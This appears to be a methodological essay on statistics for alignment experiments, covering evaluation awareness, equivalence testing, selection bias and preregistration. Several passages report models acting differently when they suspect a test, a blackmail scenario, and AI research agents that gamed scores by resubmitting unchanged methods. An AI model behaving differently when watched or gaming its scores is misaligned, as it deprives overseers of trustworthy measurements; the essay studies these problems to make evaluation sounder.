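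An easier measure is to count how often each arm's responses mention a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found such mentions in 12.7% of cases for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both without step-by-step reasoning. A gap that wide between two arms of an experiment would suggest that they differ in more than their values. The mentions also have to be separated by what the model thinks is being tested. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

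Models that mention being tested equally often may still differ in how much they suspect a test, because a model can act on suspicion without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The rate at which it used that style still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks, and in a smaller model the difference was 65 points.

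Researchers can instead look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found, in each of six models, an activation direction that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. How strongly this direction was active on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. For four of the models, even the strongest correlation was lower than one obtained with a random direction, used as a control.

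Such detectors may respond to the format of a prompt, since tests often look different from ordinary conversation. Nayan and colleagues checked a related ability, whether models could classify conversations as tests when asked. They used prompts that crossed format with purpose, so that some real requests looked like test questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Gemma-2-9B had ranked a random test above a random real conversation 68% of the time. On these prompts that fell to 51%, about chance.

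A third approach asks the model to tell the study's scenarios from real use. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from their simulation and one from their colleagues' real work with a coding assistant. When both involved the same everyday tasks, the best model identified the simulated transcript only 62% of the time. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, so the task itself must have been a strong clue. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a free tool that measures how recognisable test items are, which could help a team discard its least convincing scenarios before comparing interventions.

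The hypothetical team could test this explanation with four arms, using each prompt (the instruction or the principles) with and without a statement that the scenario is a test. If the principles work mainly by making the model suspect a test, the statement should lower the rate under the instruction to the rate under the principles, and the 8-point gap should largely disappear. Detecting an 8-point change in the gap takes about twice as many scenarios per arm as detecting the gap itself, because the estimate combines the errors of four rates instead of two. The result would be uninformative if the statement brought both rates close to zero.

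If the team has access to the model's activations, it could reduce suspicion in both arms and see whether the gap remains. Abdelnabi and Salem developed a way to steer reasoning models towards or away from awareness of a test in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* The placebo would be steering in a random direction at the same strength, because any strong disturbance of the activations might change behaviour.

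The team should keep all the responses in the main comparison and report the share that mention a test in each arm. The intervention may affect which responses mention a test, so discarding them would leave groups that are no longer comparable. For example, if the principles make the model remark on the test mainly in the most tempting scenarios, discarding those responses would leave the principles with an easier set of scenarios than the instruction. The principles would then look better even if they worked no better.

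## Showing that an intervention makes no difference

The hypothetical team wants its principles to change only how the model behaves when it could cause harm. It would like to report that the model still solves ordinary problems and answers harmless requests. Many alignment papers make this kind of claim, and others report that a method had no effect at all. An ordinary significance test cannot support either claim.

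### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Suppose the invented team asks the model 500 general-knowledge questions under the direct instruction and another 500 under the principles. It answers 70% correctly under the instruction and 69% under the principles. The p-value of 0.73 does not justify the team's conclusion that the principles do not affect capability. The standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +5 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of 5 points. A study of this size would detect a real loss of 5 points only 39% of the time.

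With 50 questions per arm, the study would fail to detect that loss more than 90% of the time. A team can more easily report "no significant loss" when it collects less data.

A non-significant result does not by itself show that an intervention has no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. The same caution applies to Korbak and colleagues' finding that their midtrained models did not differ significantly as agents, and to the remark in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that midtraining left a 4-billion-parameter model unaffected at every dose.

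### Testing against a margin

No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can rule out differences large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the largest acceptable difference. Let $\hat d$ be the score under the principles minus the score under the instruction. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests:

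$$\frac{\hat d + m}{\mathrm{SE}} \ge 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat d - m}{\mathrm{SE}} \le -1.645.$$

Two one-sided tests can show that the difference an intervention makes is smaller than a margin $m$. The first rules out a loss of $m$ or more, and the second rules out a gain of $m$ or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The true difference cannot lie beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

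A team that would welcome a gain needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test. In the invented study, the 90% interval runs from −5.8 to +3.8 points, so the team cannot claim non-inferiority with a margin of 3 points or even 5. These tests reverse the burden of proof, so a team with too little data fails them.

### How many items equivalence takes

If the true score is 70% in both arms, showing equivalence within 3 points with 80% power takes

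$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.42}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

items per arm. Either of the two tests could fail, so each may fail only 10% of the time, which is why 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84. Non-inferiority alone takes about 2,900 items per arm. If the principles really cost 1 point, only 2 points separate the truth from the margin, and that number more than doubles.

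Asking the same questions in both arms reduces the requirement, since the paired variance depends on how often the arms disagree. The share of questions on which they disagree, $D$, replaces the expression in square brackets in the formula. Suppose the invented arms had shared their 500 questions and disagreed on 75, with only the principles arm correct on 35 and only the other arm correct on 40. The difference is still 1 point, but the 90% interval shrinks to between −3.8 and +1.8, which rules out a 5-point loss but not a 3-point one.

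| Share of items on which the arms disagree | Items for ±5 points | Items for ±3 points | Items for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 8,600 |
| 15% | 510 | 1,430 | 12,800 |
| 42% (unrelated answers) | 1,440 | 4,000 | 36,000 |

Research on model compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, can give a team realistic rates of disagreement. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median disagreement was 12% of items, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they had answered different items correctly. The difficulty of a test was a poor guide to the number of items needed. Models disagreed on 14% of items in MMLU, the general-knowledge test,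 but on only 5% in GPQA, which is harder.

Singh calculates that 1,855 items are needed for 80% power with a margin of 2 points and 12% disagreement. The calculation uses a z-value of 0.84 for power, where Lakens uses 1.28. With 1,855 items, a non-inferiority test has 80% power, but an equivalence test has only about 60% and needs about 2,570 items to reach 80%.

### Claims of no loss in alignment papers

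Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained four models, introducing safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. They reported "no obvious degradations" in capability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with safety material from the start and 36.1% with none, which is encouraging, but they give no margin and no intervals for these scores. Some of the benchmarks could hardly have revealed a loss. On CommonsenseQA, the four models scored between 19.7% and 22.9%, and guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the scores had little room to fall.

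Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on documents that associate AI assistants with compassion. Their abstract reports "no degradation in standard safety benchmarks or capabilities" but does not give the size of loss that the data rule out. Lakens recommends that any abstract claiming equivalence include the equivalence bounds. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) makes a narrower claim that better fits its evidence, concluding from eight benchmarks only that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious explanation for its main results.

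A stated threshold does not help if a model can pass without evidence that its loss is below the threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* flags a fine-tuned model for capability loss only when its measured score falls by more than 5 points. A model with a true loss of exactly 5 points would go unflagged about half the time. A non-inferiority test would clear a model only if the confidence interval for its loss excluded a loss that large.

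Some papers openly report that an intervention lowers capability. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that harmful responses fell by 13.6 points and MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points, averaged over three training seeds. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the 90% interval for the 2.0-point MMLU loss on LLaMA-3-8B is 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the loss is statistically significant but within a 3-point margin. The interval for the 3.0-point loss on Yi-1.5-9B is 2.3 to 3.7 points, so that loss is not shown to be within the margin.

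The choice of measure matters as much as the margin. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), steering methods lowered scores on MMLU and school mathematics little or not at all, but several raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Some also lowered scores on coding and tool use. Needless refusal is the most likely side effect of a safety intervention, so a team should test for it directly, as Yu and colleagues did for DACE.

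### The Calibrated Instrument

An equivalence result means little if the test could not have detected a difference. In October 2026 Kaplan published a way to check whether a test can detect drift in a model's dispositions, such as its readiness to refuse harmful requests. It adapts the Calibrated Instrument, a procedure from Kaplan's September paper on techniques that make models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). In the September version, a language model rates each response from 1 to 7.

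The procedure begins with a null test, in which the unmodified model answers all 220 prompts twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero, however biased the judge is. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The average of the two sets is then the baseline for every other condition.

The next step is to test a condition known to have no effect. Kaplan used speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes the next words and the full model accepts or replaces them. The acceptance rule provably leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so any difference suggests a fault in the software. This check exposed two bugs during development. An alignment team could do a similar check by running its steering code with the strength set to zero.

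Positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect, show whether the instrument can detect a real loss. Here they were two versions of the model that skipped nearly half its layers. Their losses were 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements, and 1.07 and 1.67 in the new run. The direction and order matched, but both losses were much larger, which Kaplan attributes to random sampling and to harder problems in the new prompt set.

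Kaplan set an equivalence bound of 0.3 points before the run. Combining this bound with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, and all four occurred.

| Condition | Difference in rating (95% interval) | Significantly different? | Equivalent within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with 4-bit weights, all prompts | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | No | Yes |
| Llama with speculative decoding, all prompts | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |
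| Qwen with 3-bit weights, all prompts | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | Yes | No |
| Qwen with 4-bit weights, 40 Chinese prompts | −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10) | No | Not shown |

The last row is undetermined because its 90% interval reaches about −0.38. Yet the abstract describes the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points "on English prose and on Chinese alike". This treats non-significance as equivalence, a long-standing error that the paper was written to correct.

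The October version keeps the null test. Its positive controls are models fine-tuned on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning off, the rate of aligned answers about self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of it was harmful. The measured effect therefore grows with the share of harmful advice. But this version has no condition known to have no effect, and Kaplan says the equivalence bounds were not fixed before the measurements.

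When Kaplan compared the two samples from each of the 40 arms, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in two comparisons on self-interest, one on acceptance of human oversight and none on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such errors in every 40 comparisons. But 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, because two errors in 40 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 17%.

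With 80% power, the instrument can detect shifts on self-interest as small as about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers vary more, the smallest detectable shift is 6.5 to 11 points.

When the advice was three-quarters harmful and reasoning was on, the drift was −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The interval excludes a 3-point drop, but it doesn't account for differences between servers, which reached about 3 points. The result holds only with reasoning on.

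### Who should set the margin

In medicine, regulators often set the bounds, but researchers can also ask the people affected. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain begin to call themselves "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, so a smaller difference may not matter to them. For an alignment intervention, researchers could similarly ask developers and users how many wrong answers or needless refusals they would accept for a given gain in safety. The team that proposes the intervention should not set the bounds alone, because wide bounds make its claim of no difference easier to support.

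When researchers can't say how large an effect must be to matter, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect the study has the power to detect. For the hypothetical comparison with 500 separate questions per arm, that margin would be 8.5 points. Reporting it would at least show readers how little the study can rule out, though few developers would consider an 8-point loss negligible.

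A good equivalence margin has a stated reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in Korean and English, used 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands. All 12 models tested counted as equivalent in the two languages, although four showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for a claim that safety training does not reduce performance.

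If researchers choose the margin after seeing the result, they can always make it wide enough to contain the interval and claim equivalence. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) kept its planned margin of 5 points. Its system was equivalent to a stronger model only within 7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" and not a match. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data but calls them "exclusion bounds", and it treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful.

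Singh's audit of 16 published claims that compression did no harm shows how much the choice of margin can matter. None of the claims had stated a margin in advance. With a uniform margin of 2 points, one of the 11 claims that reported enough detail rested on too few items. An earlier analysis, which used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, had put the count at five, then at four after a separate correction. Singh published the figure of four and withdrew it ten days later.

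The margin also has to be much smaller than the benefit that the baseline provides. The invented instruction lowers harm by 10 points relative to no prompt. If a team set a 10-point margin for showing that a cheaper method is "no worse than the instruction", a method that did nothing would be at the edge of that margin.

Small losses can also add up. If a developer makes ten successive changes, and each lowers the score by 2 points but stays within the 3-point margin allowed against the previous version, the final model is 20 points worse than the original. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal the cumulative loss.

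## Choosing the best of many attempts

So far the invented team has compared one statement of principles with one instruction. In practice, teams often write and test several prompts, then publish the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate. That prompt's measured rate is usually lower than its true rate, because picking the lowest rate favours prompts that did well on the test items by chance.

### How good luck can look

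Suppose the team writes ten prompts that all have a true misbehaviour rate of 20%, so that none is better than the direct instruction. On 50 scenarios, each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best prompt should score about

$$20 - 1.54 \times 5.7 \approx 11\%.$$

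The exact binomial calculation gives 11.7%. In two out of three such contests, the best prompt produces six or fewer harmful responses, so it appears at least as good as the principles did.

This calculation assumes that each prompt is tested on its own scenarios. If all ten prompts share the same 50 scenarios, their scores differ only because of randomness in the answers. With the within-scenario variance of 0.10 assumed earlier, that randomness gives each score a standard error of 4.5 points, and the best prompt scores about 13% on average.

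Choosing the best training seed or checkpoint also exploits luck, but trained models really do differ from one another. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of $s$, and each measured rate has an error of its own with standard deviation $e$, the real share is on average

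$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} = \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 0.44.$$

In an invented example, training runs differ by 4 points and are tested on the same 50 scenarios. The best of five seeds would appear to beat the average seed by about 7 points, but its real lead would be only 3. With 500 scenarios, 89% of the apparent lead would be real. A developer who releases the best of the five models keeps the 3-point real lead. Even that lead cannot be claimed for the training recipe, because someone who runs the recipe once should expect an average model. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run usually differ less than separate runs do, so luck makes up a larger share of the best checkpoint's lead.

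### Correcting for the number of tests

Significance tests have the same problem. If the team tests each of ten useless prompts against the instruction at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

This assumes the tests are independent. Tests that share items or a comparison arm tend to produce false positives together, so the chance of at least one is somewhat lower. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. The chance of at least one false positive was 19%, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent.

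Three common corrections use stricter thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th of $m$ with $0.05/(m-k+1)$, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The table shows the results for invented p-values from ten prompts, omitting four above 0.2.

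| Rank | Invented p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0800 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

Five prompts are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg.

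Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is the better default when a single false positive would be a serious problem, for example when a developer will deploy whichever intervention scores best. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This suits a first screening, where a later experiment can catch the false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it in an exploratory study of prompt edits, and points out that 60 uncorrected tests of effects that don't exist would yield about three false positives at the 5% level.

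Stricter significance thresholds reduce power. Detecting the hypothetical 8-point difference with a paired test takes about 194 scenarios at the 5% level, but about 330 with a Bonferroni correction for ten prompts.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was not significant under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033, so the ranking of those two models is not settled.

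Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. Of the 16 tests behind its main claims, seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's method. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where no effect should appear. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours. It still corrects for all 36 pairs because the ranking compared all of them.

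### Attempts that nobody reports

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests the researchers ran. Suppose the invented team tried twenty drafts of its principles on the 50 final scenarios and published only the best. Even if every draft had a true rate of 20%, the best would score about 10% on average. A reader who sees only the published draft and its p-value can't correct for the other nineteen, whatever formula they use.

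*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulation, this practice let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one whose developer had submitted only one version.

A team can also choose among settings instead of prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. The experiment tested for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged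 from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

A researcher could therefore report anchoring, no anchoring or its opposite. Vaccaro adds that someone could pick three models from different companies that all show the effect and present them as a robustness check. The range overstates a careful researcher's freedom, because each version used one question and one model, while a real study would average over several questions. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between models. Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models show anchoring.

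### Specification curves

A team can report every version of an analysis instead of choosing one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose that researchers list every version that is justified, valid and not redundant, plot the results together to see which decisions matter, and then test all the versions jointly. The published paper, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applied the method to three findings from earlier studies and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

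The hypothetical team might cross three wordings of the instruction, two sampling temperatures, two judges and two definitions of harm, which gives 24 estimates of the gap. The curve plots these estimates in order of size, with marks below each one showing the choices that produced it. If the principles do better in 22 of the 24, and both exceptions use the same judge and the stricter definition of harm, the team can examine that combination next.

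The 24 estimates reuse the same scenarios, so they are not independent evidence. To test them jointly, a program can randomly swap the two arms' labels within each scenario, make the same swaps in all 24 versions, and recalculate the median gap. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled medians at least as far from zero as the real one. The result still depends on which versions the team considered reasonable, so leaving out unfavourable ones can bias the whole curve.

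AI agents have made it easy to search through such versions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Two groups of agents differed only in a short paragraph in the prompt that gave them opposing beliefs, and they often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. A gap between the groups remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

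An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, so reading a final report is a poor way to detect this kind of selection. Miao and colleagues propose publishing an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many analyses, at about $1.68 each.

### When a program picks the winner

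Many developers now use programs that improve prompts by proposing changes, scoring them on a small set of examples and keeping the best. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a model wrote four new versions of its own instruction at a time, and also scored the results on 600 examples the loop never used. In a preregistered experiment, the final score on a 16-item selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused examples. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

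When loops with 16 items started from an instruction that already worked well, the measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks. On unused examples, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. Stricter rules for accepting a new version, including a significance test and a second check on half the items, did not improve the final results over whole runs. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With that much error, the check can detect a large illusory gain but cannot confirm an 8-point improvement.

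Larger question sets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave results 1 to 3 points above their reference value. With randomly searched prompts, this practice was right in only 36 of 88 cases about whether tuning had helped. Their own method was right in 84. It repeatedly splits the questions, weights the prompts by their scores on one part, and measures performance on the other. The comparison favours their method because the reference value uses the same weighting rule.

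### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied this kind of search to alignment. For each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five AI agents worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly designed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

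Monitoring confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but the method was already effective. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

Even after excluding cheating attempts, the best score still depends partly on luck, because it is the highest of 150 noisy scores from different methods. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so an average over four of them has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. With an error that large, the best of 150 equally good methods would look nearly 5 points better than it was. This is only a rough estimate, because the real scoring rule was more complicated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best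 of about 150 scores biases the result upwards, so they tested the methods in three other ways.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark | A different data set or new scenarios for the same failure | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri audits | Conversations of one, three or five turns, with scenarios invented by another model | The chosen method beat the untrained model on almost every failure and length |
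| Larger models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | The gain on the hidden benchmark persisted |

Luck on the original benchmarks cannot explain these results, so they are good evidence that the methods improved behaviour. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to run on the other two tests, so they treat Petri, which they did not use for selection, as the final test.

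Two other findings lack this protection. In one, the best agent-designed method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas. But this comparison used the original benchmarks, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. It would be fairer to retrain the winning methods from both sides with new seeds and test them on new items.

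The other finding is that the methods "largely" preserved general ability. A method failed the capability check only if its confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

In another experiment, an agent used more than 50 sets of training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as the independent test.

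### Training close to the test

A method can also fit a test too closely even when chance plays no part. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in scenarios like the blackmail experiment. They trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The misbehaviour rate, averaged over three kinds of scenario, fell from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

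But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Testing on more scenarios of the original kind would only have confirmed the 1% rate more precisely, because the model had improved on them. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Another data set, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did better with a small fraction of the text. Training on it improved behaviour in the original scenarios about as much as training on the largest set of close imitations, and this model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The original scenarios were a much harder test for the advice data than for the imitations, because the advice data looked so different from them. But the researchers had used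 those scenarios to compare many data sets, so the separate audit matters.

### Develop on one set, test once on another

The invented team can avoid most of these problems by splitting its scenarios into a development set and a held-out set before it writes any prompts. It uses the development set as often as it likes to compare twenty drafts of the principles and twenty of the instruction. It then chooses one of each by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest misbehaviour rate, and tests those two prompts once on the held-out set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that, although the model is not trained on the items, separating the sets keeps the choice of prompts from biasing the final estimate.

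The final test is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple drafts, however many the team wrote. About 194 paired scenarios would still give 80% power to detect an 8-point difference. Testing all twenty drafts of the principles against the instruction on the final scenarios, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 370 scenarios for the same power.

All rewordings of a scenario have to go into the same set, or the held-out items will partly repeat the development items. Ideally, someone outside the team writes some of the held-out scenarios, with different settings and temptations, so the test can also reveal a prompt that works only on the team's own kind of scenario. For a training method, the team should choose the recipe during development, then train new models with new seeds for the final test.

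If the principles do no better than the instruction on the held-out set, the team reports that result. It can revise the principles and try again, but those 194 scenarios now belong to the development set, so the next claim has to be tested on new ones.

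## Preregistration: fixing the plan before the data

A held-out set protects a comparison only if the team tests on it once, using a judge, exclusions and outcome chosen in advance. Readers usually have to trust that the team did this. Preregistration lets them check, because the team publishes its hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a dated public record before it collects the data.

### What registration does and does not do

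A p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If a team would have switched judges or dropped unfavorable scenarios after a disappointing result, its true risk of a false positive is above 5%, even if it ran only one analysis. A registered plan prevents such changes or makes them visible.

A result is confirmatory if the researcher specified the test before seeing the data, and exploratory if the data suggested the test. Suppose the invented team registers a comparison across all its scenarios and finds no significant gap, but then notices that the principles did much better in scenarios about money. The pattern may be real, but when there are many types of scenario, one could easily show a gap by chance. The team can report the pattern as exploratory and test it on new scenarios about money.

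Registration does not repair a weak design. A registered study with 50 scenarios per arm would still probably miss an 8-point improvement, and a registered judge can still be biased towards one arm. The team can change the plan after registering it, provided that they disclose and explain the changes.

### Evidence from the human sciences

Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

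Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, summarise three comparisons of preregistered and non-preregistered studies in psychology. Across the three, 44% to 64% of the preregistered studies reported positive results, compared with 66% to 96% of the others. All three comparisons included registered reports, a stricter format in which a journal reviews the plan before the data exist.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results,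 although it found neither.

The amount of scrutiny may explain the difference. Wiseman and Watt examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, whose administrators review each confirmatory plan and request revisions to almost all. Of 100 registered hypotheses, 16% had significant support, compared with 46.6% of 204 hypotheses in unregistered studies from the same journals. If psychic abilities do not exist, about 5% of honest tests should produce significant results by chance, so the 16% rate suggests that registration did not fix every problem.

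None of these comparisons assigned studies to registration at random, and researchers who register may be more careful in other ways. The comparisons also cover experiments on people rather than language models. They support registration as a precaution that takes little effort, especially when someone reviews the plan, but they do not show how much it would change results in alignment research.

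### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers who use it record the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". If the model runs on a company's servers, they also record the access date, because the company may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. If the model is downloadable, they identify the exact weights file and any compression.

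The plan includes every prompt word for word, because small differences in wording or format can change a model's behaviour. It also fixes the sampling settings, maximum response length, time limits and number of retries. Otherwise, a team could let its favoured arm reason at greater length.

If a language model is the judge, the researcher registers its version and prompt, along with the rules for handling refusals and disagreements between judges. The plan also specifies the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. The researcher must label any other analysis "exploratory".

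The plan needs a rule for exclusions because models sometimes refuse to answer or produce unusable text. Suppose that in the invented study the model refused to continue in ten scenarios under the principles and in two under the instruction. Counting refusals as harmless gives the original rates of 12% and 20%. Dropping them gives 6 out of 40 (15%) and 10 out of 48 (21%), so the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 6. Both rules are defensible, so the team should choose one before it knows which makes the results look better.

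The most unusual field is the pilot history, where researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro does not treat fifteen trial prompts as misconduct, but readers need to know about them because the team may have picked the registered prompt for its results.

The plan also covers robustness checks, so a team that plans to test three models has to name all three and report all three results. Plans can have stages, with rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, lengthen the context by 500 tokens". Finally, the researcher says which data and code will be public and confirms that data collection has not begun.

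A short registration for the invented study might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The principles lead to fewer harmful responses than the one-line instruction. |
| Model | Exact version and access dates. The program stops if the provider returns a different version. |
| Prompts | Full text of both, attached. Both go in the system prompt. |
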